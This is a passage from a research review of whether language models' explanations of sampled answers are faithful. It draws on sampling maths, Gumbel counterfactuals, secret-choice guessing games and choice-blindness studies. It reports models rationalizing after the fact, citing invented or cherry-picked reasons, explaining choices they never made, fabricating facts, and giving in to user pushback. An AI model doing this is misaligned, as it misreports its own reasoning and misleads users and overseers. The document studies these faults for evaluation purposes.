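Sober's account is probably closest to how users understand an explanation. Someone who reads that the model chose B rather than A because of the statute's purpose will assume that the purpose outweighed whatever supported A. Under Hitchcock's criterion, the purpose can be part of an explanation even if that assumption is false.

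*The demand for contrastive explanations* (Elzein, 2018) describes another way to defend Hitchcock. Perhaps the reasons for B are active causes only when B comes out, and the reasons for A only when A does. The two outcomes would then have different causes despite their shared history. The philosopher Peter Lipton's "difference condition" rules this out, because it requires a cause of the actual outcome that has no counterpart for the alternative. In the legal case there is always a counterpart, because the network processed the arguments for both A and B before the decoder drew anything, and did so identically in both runs.

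Elzein writes about people facing hard decisions, where their reasons do not clearly favour one option. She argues that even if physics determines what they do, their reasons may not explain why they chose as they did. If someone tampered with a woman's brain to make her choose one option, the tampering would explain why she chose it over the other, but not in a way that made the choice hers. The random number in a decoder similarly fully determines the answer but has no bearing on which party should win.

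*The Explanation of Chance Events* goes further than Lewis, arguing that even a chance event with a good explanation happens, in a sense, for no reason if its probability was fixed beforehand. A language model's probabilities are fixed once the network has computed its scores and the decoder has applied its settings, and nothing about the case affects the outcome after that.

### What the model could truthfully write

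If a model gives A a 60% probability and B 40%, and sampling picks B, the model could truthfully write that the considerations slightly favoured A and that B came out by chance. "I chose B because B is better" would be false even if B is the better answer in law, because the network gave A the higher score. A less informative but still true explanation would be that the case was close and another run might well have gone the other way.

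The first of these statements assumes that the scores reflected considerations about the case. Option A might have scored higher merely because it was listed first, in which case a model could correctly report that the choice was close but be wrong about why A was favored. The answer distribution shows which answer was likelier and by how much, but not why. Finding the reason requires further experiments, such as swapping the order of the options.

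The sentence "I answered B because the purpose of the statute supports it" is harder to judge. Its accuracy depends on how the statute's purpose affected the probabilities of the answers, and on whether "because" is meant to explain why the model answered B or why it answered B rather than another option.

### Invented and selected reasons

Suppose that the statute's purpose adds 1.0 to the score of B. Without it, A's lead would grow from 0.4 to 1.4, so the probability of B would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. Suppose also that the model's explanation cites a precedent in favour of B, but the probabilities stay at 0.60 and 0.40 when a researcher deletes the precedent from the question. The precedent may exist and may support B, but that part of the explanation is false because the precedent did not influence the answer.

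The statute's purpose, by contrast, did influence the answer. But if the model mentions the purpose only when the draw gives B, and the statute's wording only when the draw gives A, it is selecting real considerations to suit the sampled answer. Each explanation could still be factually accurate on its own. The purpose supports B, the network responded to it, and B would have been less likely without it. In Lewis's terms, it belongs to the causal history of B.

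Such an explanation misleads because it leaves out the stronger considerations on the other side, so the reader concludes that the purpose decided the case. A barrister can present one side without misleading anyone because everybody knows that is the job. But a judge who found one side's arguments slightly stronger, and then gave only the other side's as the grounds for the verdict, would mislead people even if every sentence were correct.

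This answers the question left open earlier about the burden-of-proof argument, which raised B's score but not above A's. The model reports accurately if it cites the argument as one of the things that made B possible, but it rationalizes if it says the argument put B ahead of A.

Invented and selected reasons need different tests. A researcher can test for an invented reason by removing it from the prompt and checking whether the probabilities change. This works best for reasons that appear only in the prompt, since a network may have learned a famous precedent in training and respond to it even if the user doesn't mention it. Removing a selected reason does change the probabilities, so the researcher must compare explanations across runs to see whether the model picked it to fit the answer.

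*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) proposes crediting models with generating a rationale when the rationale is plausible, but with explaining a decision only when there is evidence that they have identified what produced it. Tests like these could provide that evidence.

### Replaying a draw with the same luck

Explanations often include a claim about what would have happened otherwise, such as "without the statute's purpose, I would have answered A". It is not obvious what would make this true of a sampled answer. One approach is to describe the draw so that its luck can stay the same while the scores change. The Gumbel-max method does this by adding a separate random number to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total:

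answer = argmax_i (z_i / T + g_i)

As before, z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The noise g_i comes from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). "Argmax" means the token with the largest sum. The method selects each token with exactly the probability that the softmax formula gives it. With two tokens, it selects B if B's noise exceeds A's by more than A's lead in score, d, which has probability 1 / (1 + exp(d)). For a lead of 0.4 that is 0.40, which matches the softmax formula.

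Suppose that the temperature is 1, B's score is 0, and the noise happens to be 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

| A's lead in score | Total for A | Total for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | B |
| 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | A |

With this noise, the answer changes from B to A when A's lead passes 0.8. We can therefore say that this particular run produced B by luck, and how much stronger the case for A would have had to be to change the answer.

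*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of sampler, built for two small open models. The software saves the state of the random number generator at every token so that it can recreate the noise later. The paper illustrates the idea with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with fresh noise, it may thank the user for asking instead of giving a reason. With the original noise, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender. This is an illustration, not a finding, but the method could help in a study of explanations because, when the noise is the same after both answers, any difference between the explanations comes from the answer and not from separate random draws.

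Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer what noise could have produced a finished text, then work out what the text would have been if the model had been altered. They found that common ways of altering models have side effects. For example, an intervention aimed at gender also changed unrelated continuations. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) used recorded noise to generate alternative versions of students' writing.

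In the legal case, someone who sees only that the model answered B knows that B's noise exceeded A's by more than 0.4. Without the statute's purpose, B's noise would have had to exceed A's by more than 1.4 for B to win. The probability of that is 0.198, compared with 0.401 for the original margin, so B would still have won in 0.198 / 0.401, or 49%, of the cases in which it originally won. The model's claim that it would have answered A without the statute's purpose therefore has about an even chance of being right.

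Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), argues for a much simpler method, which is to run the model again on the changed question. Without the purpose, the model answers A 80% of the time. On this view, that is the whole answer, because the original B is not evidence of what a different question would have produced. The gap between 51% and 80% comes entirely from assuming that a run's luck would have carried over to the changed question.

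Beckers objects that this assumption concerns the sampler and does not follow from the model's probabilities. Samplers that produce the same probabilities can differ in what would have happened. Suppose the original answer was A, and a change to the question raises A's probability from 0.60 to 0.70. If the decoder puts A first on the line both times, the same random number would certainly give A again, because every number below 0.60 is also below 0.70. If the decoder instead puts B first for the changed question, B occupies the line up to 0.30 and A the rest, so only half of the numbers below 0.60 would give A. With a new random number, the chance of A would be 70%. The probabilities give no reason to prefer any one of these three figures.

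Chatzi and colleagues chose the Gumbel method partly for its counterfactual stability, which means that it keeps the original answer unless the change makes some other answer relatively more likely. Stability helps produce texts that stay close to the original. But Beckers points out that people who want to explain an answer usually look for small changes that would have altered it, and stability makes these harder to find. If a model draws a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probabilities, and a changed prompt leaves the probabilities equal, stability implies that it would have drawn the same number again. The Gumbel method also adds assumptions beyond stability. In one of Beckers's examples, a fresh run would choose between two remaining options with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, while the Gumbel method gives 0.35 and 0.65, although nothing in the original result justifies the difference.

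Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other samplers are possible, and defend theirs by its long use in research on human choice. Beckers's method is better for judging what a model says about itself, because users don't take "I would have answered A" as a claim about Gumbel noise, and anyone with access to the model can check the claim by running the model again. Under either method, the model would need to add "probably" or "perhaps" for the claim to be honest.

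### Recording the odds and explaining both answers

To test whether a model rationalizes sampled answers, a researcher can first record its answer distribution, either by reading the token probabilities or, if the provider hides them, by asking the question many times. With 400 runs, an estimate of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.05. Questions with near-even odds are the most useful because the sampled answer contradicts the model's argument more often. If a model always argued for the likelier answer, the sampled answer would contradict the argument in 40% of runs at odds of 60/40, but in only 5% at 95/5. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, whose simulation drew actions separately from arguments, also notes that the two can disagree most easily near even odds.

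The researcher then branches at the answer, restarting the model from the same text with A in one copy and B in the other. If the answer comes before any reasoning, the researcher can type B instead of waiting for the decoder to draw it. The network receives the same text either way, so it computes the same probabilities for what follows. If the model reasons first, the researcher has to branch earlier, where both answers are still likely.

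The researcher asks for an explanation only after the answer is in place, using the same neutral words in both branches and asking many times in each. Asking earlier can change the answer. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that requesting a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' main choices.

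Finally, raters who do not know the odds score whether each explanation defends the given option, reveals how close the odds were, or mentions chance. An explanation can do all three. The researcher also needs a question with lopsided odds for comparison, since some models may call every question difficult. The following table shows invented scores for two models, with 100 explanations per row.

| Model | Odds of A and B | Answer explained | Defends the answer | Calls it a close decision | Mentions chance |
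|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60/40 | A | 97 | 12 | 0 |
| X | 60/40 | B | 95 | 13 | 1 |
| X | 95/5 | A | 98 | 11 | 0 |
| Y | 60/40 | A | 93 | 71 | 22 |
| Y | 60/40 | B | 92 | 74 | 25 |
| Y | 95/5 | A | 97 | 6 | 2 |

Both models defend whichever answer they receive. Model X's explanations describe the decision as close about as often when the odds were 95/5 as when they were 60/40, so this description carries no information about the odds. Model Y's explanations do carry such information, but Y could have inferred from the question alone that it was hard. The researcher would therefore need an outsider's guess as a baseline, as in the experiment with the job candidate. A model might also have learned to mention random sampling in every explanation, which would be true but no more informative than X's remark.

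These scores do not show whether the model invented a reason or selected it from real influences. To find out, the researcher removes each reason that appears mainly in one branch from the question, one at a time, and measures the answer distribution again. Suppose 80 of the 100 explanations for B cite the statute's purpose and only 10 of those for A do. If removing the purpose from the question lowers the probability of B from 0.40 to 0.20, the model is selecting a real influence. If the probability stays at 0.40, the model probably invented the influence.

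### Why use chance, and what happens without it

Randomness is useful in this test because the draw contains no reason for either answer. In most of the human experiments, the true cause of a choice was uncertain, or the person had a preference the researchers could not fully observe. Two runs of a model that split at the draw are identical up to that point. As in a medical trial that assigns treatments at random, any systematic difference afterward is therefore an effect of the draw. If the model's explanation is that the wording was decisive in one branch and that the purpose was decisive in the other, that difference arose after the answer.

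Rationalization doesn't require a random draw, however. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple probe could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then changed the model's answer by pushing the activations along the direction the probe had identified. When they steered models towards wrong answers, some of the written reasoning supported those answers with false premises, and some gave true premises that didn't imply the answer. Often the reasoning had both faults. The steering caused these answers, and the reasoning could not justify it.

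An ordinary bias could have the same effect at temperature zero. If a model always favors whichever party appears first in the question, it will give the same verdict in every run and may justify it each time by citing the wording of the statute. The researcher would have to swap the order of the parties, rather than repeat the question, to discover that the statute's wording had not determined the verdict.

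## A secret choice that was never made

In the legal case, the decoder had sampled an answer before the user asked for reasons. In a guessing game, a model may have to report a choice before the decoder has sampled one. The model writes that it has secretly picked an object, answers yes-or-no questions about it, and reveals it at the end. The model seems to be recalling the object, but it may not have chosen one until the decoder sampled the name.

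Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a simple way to see that the model never chose an object. If a player gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the player then regenerates that reply, as some chat programs allow, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits them just as well. Someone who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one both times. Shanahan and colleagues say the possible objects exist in "superposition", meaning a probability distribution that shrinks with each answer.

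*Demystifying the oracle* turns the game into a classroom exercise and compares it to the "surprise" version of 20 questions described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. In that version, nobody picks an object in advance, and one emerges from the questions the guesser happens to ask.

### Secrets that seem to drift

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had one model secretly choose an item from a list of ten numbers or ten named things and then answer a second model's questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so their question could not affect the main game. The reported item often changed from one turn to the next.

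| Model | Turns on which the reported number changed | Turns on which the reported thing changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Almost every game contained at least one change. The models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling of their replies did not cause the changes. Luo and colleagues treat the probabilities in the copied conversation as the model's "internal belief state" and conclude that its hidden goal drifted during the game.

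A simpler explanation is that each copy contains more text than the last, so the network computes new probabilities each time. The reports can therefore change even if there was never a target. Some changes are even signs of competence. If the first report is 34 and the model then answers that its number is above 50, a later report has to differ from 34 to fit that answer.

One of the paper's results supports this reading. The researchers trained a Qwen model to keep its reported probabilities close to those at the start of the game. The reported number then changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but every game still contained contradictory answers. If the reports and the yes-or-no answers had come from one stored number, steadier reports should have meant fewer contradictions.

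### Ten options and a scripted reply

Shkolnikov designed a version of the game in which the starting point is known exactly, and ran it on two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models received ten options, numbered 0 to 9, each with a two-digit value, and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The software inserted "DONE" itself, and later added five questions with scripted yes-or-no answers.

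The software saved the network's state at six points in the game, the first before any questions, and branched from each saved state. Each branch added a question such as "Which option did you choose? Answer with the index only." The software then read the probabilities of the ten possible replies from the network, without sampling one.

| What the text already contained | What the model reported later |
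|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose and "DONE" | Answers spread over the ten options |
| A statement that its secret choice was index 8 | Index 8, with about 99.9% of the probability |
| A choice that the decoder had sampled earlier | The sampled choice, in about 99% of branches |

In the second condition, the hidden instructions at the start of the conversation included the statement. When the researcher asked for the option's value instead of its index, both models gave the right value in all 160 cases. Evidently, they can keep using a secret choice throughout a game if the text contains one.

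In the first condition, the reports changed between questions much as Luo and colleagues had found, but they hardly changed when the choice was stated. The comparison slightly exaggerates the instability, because two of the scripted answers together ruled out every option except 8, and a model that took them into account should have moved towards it. Even so, the results can be explained without assuming that the model started with a belief and then changed it.

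The third condition is the closest to ordinary conversation. The model assigns probability to several options, and the decoder samples one and adds it to the text. From then on, the model treats that option as its choice.

### Why identical transcripts rule out different choices

If the first condition were run 100 times, every run would contain the same instructions, "DONE" and question about the choice, so the ten probabilities would also be the same. (Rounding could cause tiny differences between separate runs, but Shkolnikov's branches start from one saved state.) The runs would first differ when the decoder draws an answer, which might be 3 in one run and 7 in another.

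If the model had secretly chosen 3 in the first run and 7 in the second, the two runs would have differed before the draw. They did not differ, so at least one of the reports is false if both mean that the model had picked the reported option earlier in the game.

This argument leaves open a choice that all the runs share. Perhaps the state after "DONE" somehow encodes 7 every time. In that case the runs that report 7 are right and the others are wrong. If p_i is the probability that the model reports option i, and c is the shared choice, then

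share of true reports = p_c ≤ max_i p_i

If all ten options are equally likely, at least 90% of the reports are false. If one option has a probability of 0.6, at least 40% are false. A researcher can calculate this minimum without knowing what happens inside the network.

The scripted "DONE" matters because a model that wrote its own acknowledgement could write "Got it!" in one run and "Okay, ready" in another. The runs would then have different states, and that difference could be connected to the later choice. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a model could even encode its object in the visible conversation. It can't do so if the acknowledgement is the same single word in every run. Regenerating the last reply meets the same condition, since everything before that reply stays the same.

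At temperature zero, barring rounding differences, a given conversation can lead to only one reveal. That is weak grounds for saying that the model had chosen all along, because a different series of questions might have led it to reveal something else. Shkolnikov also points out that even a deterministic reveal comes from a state that the network computed after receiving the request to reveal, so it doesn't establish what the earlier state contained.

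### Other tests of a missing secret

Shkolnikov tested only two fairly small models, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told each of 17 models to think of an integer from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they asked whether it was thinking of 1, of 2, and so on, 200 times for each number, without ever asking it to reveal the number.

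Suppose a model really picks a number each time, choosing i with probability q_i. If it answers honestly, it will say yes to the question about i with the same probability. Since it must have picked one of the ten numbers, the ten probabilities of a yes should add up to 1. For eleven of the 17 models the sum was below 0.05, meaning that they almost always denied having picked the number they were asked about. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 came close to 1, with a sum of 1.085, but this was probably a coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

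Huang and colleagues also asked models to pick one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, for example by implying that the object was both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. This is weaker evidence that the model never picked an object, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 games when the researchers gave it the object at every step, along with the correct rankings of all the objects.

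*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a model which sees only the public conversation can't keep a secret word. Suppose that "planet" and "jungle" both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses the letter A. The correct reply is yes for "planet" and no for "jungle". The model receives the same text in both cases, so it has the same probabilities of replying yes or no and can't be reliably right for both words.

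The proof only works if the secret varies between games. A model that always arrived at "planet" from the same opening could play consistently by working the word out again at every turn. But a model cannot pick "planet" in one run and "jungle" in another, and remember which it picked, if the two runs have identical text.

To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and branched the conversation. One branch asked the model to reveal its secret, and five others each asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the game so far. The model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. They ran the same test on a second game, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness.

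| What the model could use | Passed at Hangman | Passed at the illness game |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The visible conversation and all its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |

The ranges cover four models, with 50 games each. At Hangman, the larger of two OpenAI models often confirmed several words, while the smaller one tended to deny them all. Four add-on memory systems did not help at Hangman, where none exceeded 14%. These systems store and retrieve parts of the conversation, but the secret was never stated in it.

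### Where a real choice could be kept

The much better results with hidden reasoning show that the argument from identical transcripts applies only when everything the network receives is the same. If a model writes "my word is planet" in reasoning that the user never sees, and the software includes that reasoning in later requests, the model can report its choice accurately because the network receives it as text. Two runs with identical visible conversations can therefore contain different secrets.

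Shanahan and colleagues suggested in a footnote that a model could record a specific object in a hidden monologue. Baldelli and colleagues later gave models a short private note that they updated after each turn. With the best version of this method, the largest Qwen model passed every Hangman test. *Lying to Win* (2026), which also uses a guessing game, has the model write its selected object in a separate field on every turn, so researchers can compare the object it reveals with the one it recorded.

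Current products differ in how much of a model's earlier reasoning they keep. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude can build on earlier reasoning that the developer's software passes back. That reasoning may contain a choice the user can't see, so users can't conclude from the visible chat alone that the model never made one.

Even when a model does make a secret choice, it can't use that choice in a later report if the software has discarded the reasoning that recorded it. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3 in its ordinary chat interface, which displays a summary of the reasoning. The model picked GALAXY on the first turn. When the player asked about the letter A on the next turn, the model reasoned from the word JUNGLE and replied that there was no A. If the player had then asked for the word and the model had said JUNGLE, that would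 have been false, even though it matched all the answers it had given the player.

A model with hidden reasoning can perform well without having kept its choice from the start. Huang and colleagues also tried a magician's routine in which a person thinks of four numbers, rearranges them, sets one aside and discards the rest until one is left. The last number always equals the one set aside. Without written reasoning, the best model got this right in 26% of trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, got it right in all 150. But because the routine works for any four numbers, a model could pass by inventing them when asked for the result and then working through the steps.

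GPT-4.1 often refused to complete the routine because the conversation contained no numbers. Huang and colleagues count this as a mistake, though the model's reason seems accurate.

### When a strong preference looks like a choice

At a temperature of 0.1, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o confirmed that it was thinking of 7 in 89.5% of conversations and almost never confirmed any other number. Its probabilities summed to 0.985, which nearly passes the test for a real secret, so it is not clear that we should say it hadn't chosen 7.

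*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the point at which a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable. By that definition, a model with a strong and lasting preference for 7 is committed to it before anyone asks. "My number is 7" would be a good description of what the model was going to say, but it would still be wrong as a report of a choice that was made in this run and might have gone differently in another. Shkolnikov accepts that a model may strongly favour one number, and objects only to treating the later report as evidence of an earlier commitment. Most of the reports in the first condition can't be defended by pointing to a strong preference, because they were spread over the ten options.

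Researchers can also look for a commitment inside the network. In an experiment reported in *Hidden Commitment* (2026), models answered questions from two documents that supported different answers, and researchers used the models' internal activations to predict which document each answer would follow. They tested the measure on pairs of random cases, one where the answer followed the first document and one where it followed the second. In a Qwen model, it ranked the two correctly 99.4% of the time. But the signal was clear only when the model was about to produce its answer, and much weaker at the end of the prompt.

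Researchers could use a similar method to search for a number in the state after "DONE". They might find a favourite number that all runs share, which would be good evidence for a choice in the weaker sense. They could not find 3 in one run and 7 in another, because every run has the same state at that point.

*There is no one there* describes an informal secret-number experiment on the forum LessWrong. A reply objects that people also confabulate about their inner states, and that this does not show they lack consciousness. That is a good reason not to use the game as a test of consciousness. But the game does test whether a report matches an earlier event, and a person who misremembers a number did at least think of one.

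### Explanations that follow the draw

Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option, and required the reply to begin "I chose index N because", with the number filled in. When the decoder had sampled an option and the software had added it to the text, the explanations matched that option. In another condition, the hidden instructions supplied index 8 as the choice and its being even as the reason, and the models gave that reason in their explanations. Shkolnikov concludes that an explanation can rationalize a sampled choice without showing that the stated reason caused the choice.

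The conclusion is sound, but the experiment shows less about rationalization than it may seem to, because the scoring rule extracted only the index that the explanation named. Any sensible explanation for choosing index 8 will mention 8, whether the reason it gives is true or invented. Suppose the model writes that it chose index 8 because 84 is a large number. The model may have invented that reason, or large values may really have raised an option's probability. Replacing 84 with a small number would help show which.

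The required opening also prevents the model from giving the most accurate reply, that it hadn't chosen anything before the draw. So we can't tell from this experiment how often a model would give a reason if it were free to decline.

Baldelli and colleagues' demonstration on commercial chat programs has the opposite problem. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all began a game of Hangman as if a secret word existed. After one guess, the researchers asked them to be completely honest and to admit it if they could not see a secret word in the conversation. All three then wrote that they had no fixed word, and GPT-5.1 added that its earlier claim to be thinking of one had been role-play. The models could therefore describe their situation correctly when prompted, but the request had practically told them what to write. A neutral question such as "When did you choose the word?" would be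 a better test.

### Answers the model itself ranked lower

In the guessing game, there may be no earlier choice for a report to match. Shkolnikov's second experiment used questions with a correct answer to show that a report can also contradict what the model rated as more likely. The models received a log of 20 factory events and answered counting questions about it, such as whether a log with seven warnings contained more than five. Shkolnikov recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before sampling an answer.

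Sampling sometimes produced the false answer even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. How often this could happen depended heavily on the decoder, which removed unlikely answers before the draw, as top-p does. The false answer remained after this step in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false. If that rate applied to both models, false answers would make up about 5% of Gemma's samples and a little over 1% of Qwen's.

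Shkolnikov then replaced the decoder with a selector that chose at random, regardless of the model's probabilities. It returned the false answer about 53% of the time, although the models had favoured the true answer in most cases. Someone who saw only the conversations might have concluded that the models had misread the log or were lying about it.

These false answers would be a useful starting point for a study of explanations, because the log shows the right answer and the recorded probabilities show which answer the model favoured. If a model that had favoured "Yes" explained that it answered "No" because it had counted only four warnings, the explanation would be wrong about the log and probably about the model too. Shkolnikov's second experiment measured only the yes-or-no answers, so it does not show whether a model would defend the false answer or correct it.

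## Models told that they chose the other answer

In Shkolnikov's experiments, models treated a sampled option as their own choice once it was in the text. A researcher can also leave a model's answer in the text but tell the model it gave a different one, much as experimenters handed people the photograph they had rejected.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people and models would notice if they were told they had chosen the other response. Both picked the better of two AI responses to the same message. The pairs came from a public dataset in which annotators had already marked the better response. AI companies collect such judgments from human annotators and use them to train models towards the responses people prefer. Models can also do the judging.

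### What the annotators' reasons were about

Fifty annotators recruited online each judged 20 pairs of responses. After half of their choices, they saw a single response on a new page and were asked for their reasons. Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected, shown under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The annotators noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), compared with 13% in the original photograph experiment, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

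Wu had AI raters sort the 200 justifications by the response they referred to, and then checked the results by hand.

| What the justification drew on | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator noticed the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the annotator had really picked | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The substituted response | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
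| Neither in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

In one case from the third row, an annotator picked a response explaining that the "morning star" is Venus. The page then showed the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the annotator praised its "specific and accurate information".

People failed to notice 91% of the swaps, but a much smaller share of their explanations was clearly false. Of the 182 justifications written without noticing the swap, only 42 (23%) drew on the substituted response, while 69 (38%) drew on the response the person had picked. Those 69 may be accurate accounts of the original choice, written from memory by people who had barely looked at the new page.

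### Fifteen models and a false statement

Wu asked fifteen models from eight companies to choose between the responses in each of 200 pairs and give reasons. In one condition, the user's next message misstated the choice. If the model had chosen B, the message began "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. In a control condition, the same wording named the response that the model had chosen. In a third condition, the user described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. In all three conditions, the model's first answer stayed in the conversation.

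Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in between 4.1% and 33.0%. Open disagreement was far more effective: across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. (A coding error had combined the two manipulations for the other two models.)

These two rates measure different things. A model can change its verdict to match a user's opinion, perhaps for no good reason, without saying anything false about its earlier choice, but a model that accepts the false statement goes on to explain a choice it never made.

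DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false statements in a pilot, but Wu prints an exchange in which it accepted one. It had chosen Response B because "it attempts to refocus the conversation on practical steps", and had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When the user said it had preferred A, it wrote that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant" and that B "introduces an unnecessary and confusing tangent", apparently referring to the same attempt to refocus the conversation.

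DeepSeek-V3 did not need to make up facts for this, because it could judge the same features the opposite way. Models sometimes make up facts to support an answer they have adopted. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 2,763 responses in which models had followed a wrong answer supplied in the prompt, looking for claims that the model knew the answer independently. Llama 4 Maverick made such claims in 15.2% of its responses, or about 9% after correcting for scoring errors. Four other models did so in about 5% to 6%. When the prompt placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, though there is no such village.

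### When only the letter remained

In a further test, Wu had the models give only a letter as their first answer, without reasons. Four of the fifteen models then accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often, and six rejected nearly all the false statements whether or not they had given reasons.

Wu writes in the abstract that removing the reasoning made this blindness "surge from near-zero to over 50%". That is true of DeepSeek-R1 but not of the fifteen models in general. Wu also concludes that models detect the false statement by shallow text matching, not by monitoring themselves. This is a reasonable account of the four models that got worse, but even they could still read the letter, and comparing a B with an A is very simple text matching.

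The missing reasons may have mattered because they argued against the other response. A model that praises A contradicts more of its own text if it has just written several sentences calling A repetitive than if it has written only "B". DeepSeek-R1 normally reasons at length before it answers, but Wu's software removed that reasoning too, so the later request contained none of the considerations that had led to the letter.

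The high detection rates are not evidence of self-knowledge either. Anyone who read the conversation, including a different model, could see that the user had misstated the choice. To show self-knowledge by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, a model would have to do better than such an outside reader.

### Why weak preferences gave way

Models accepted the false statement more often when, in Wu's terms, their original preference was weak. One would expect this if the statement adds a fixed amount to the other response's score. If it adds 1.0, a first choice that led by 0.4 falls behind by 0.6 and the model switches, but a first choice that led by 3.0 still leads by 2.0.

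However, Wu did not measure the models' scores. Wu counted a preference as strong if the model had picked the response that the dataset's annotators preferred, and as weak if it had picked the other. But a model could be almost certain of a choice that annotators disagreed with, or nearly undecided about one they agreed with. The dataset's labels are also an uncertain guide to quality, since Wu's fifty participants agreed with them only 56.1% of the time.

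This definition suggests another explanation. When a "weak" choice went against the annotators, the model was falsely told that it had chosen the response they preferred. That response may have been easier to defend, so a model that reread both might have had good reason to switch. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could measure the probabilities of A and B when the model first answers, then compare pairs with similar odds, some where the false statement names the annotators' preferred response and some where it names the other.

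### A first answer counts for more when it is the model's own

Wu's models had to choose between their own text and a user's account of it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of a model's first answer when nobody misstates it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. For the town of Ban Pa Sak, for example, the options were 16.8 and 25.3.

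The model answered once and then received a second prompt asking for a final answer. In half the conditions this prompt showed the first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. The prompt also described advice from a fictional second model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out, and the prompt put the adviser's accuracy at between 50% and 100%. Kumaran and colleagues read the model's confidence from its token probabilities, after rescaling them to match how often it was right. This let them measure its confidence in the first answer without leaving a record of the measurement in the conversation.

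Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Seeing the first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it. Three larger models showed the same bias.

| Model | Fall in changed answers when the first answer was visible (percentage points) | Rise in confidence |
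|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | Not measurable |

The extra confidence had no basis, because seeing the first answer gave the model no new information about latitudes. That answer came from probabilities the model could compute again from the same question. When there was no advice and the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence almost exactly matched an ideal reasoner's. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 0.21 too high.

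Simple copying does not explain the effect. In an easy task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the software sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time. The bias also appeared with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so it does not require the model to recall facts from training.

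One test changed only the stated source of the first answer, which the prompt attributed to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias toward keeping a visible answer had disappeared. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a drive for self-consistency.

This result is good evidence that describing an answer as the model's own matters. The reason is less certain, because the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown. Gemma may have given weight to its own answer as coming from a fairly reliable source, and none to the other model's answer because nothing indicated that it was reliable. In a fairer comparison, the prompt would describe the other model as exactly as accurate as Gemma.

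In some models, seeing the first answer had little effect when the imaginary adviser disagreed. GPT-4o changed its answer 83.8% of the time with its first answer visible and 87.9% with it hidden. The effect was larger in Gemma, which changed its answer 39.2% of the time with its first answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden.

### Later work on the same bias

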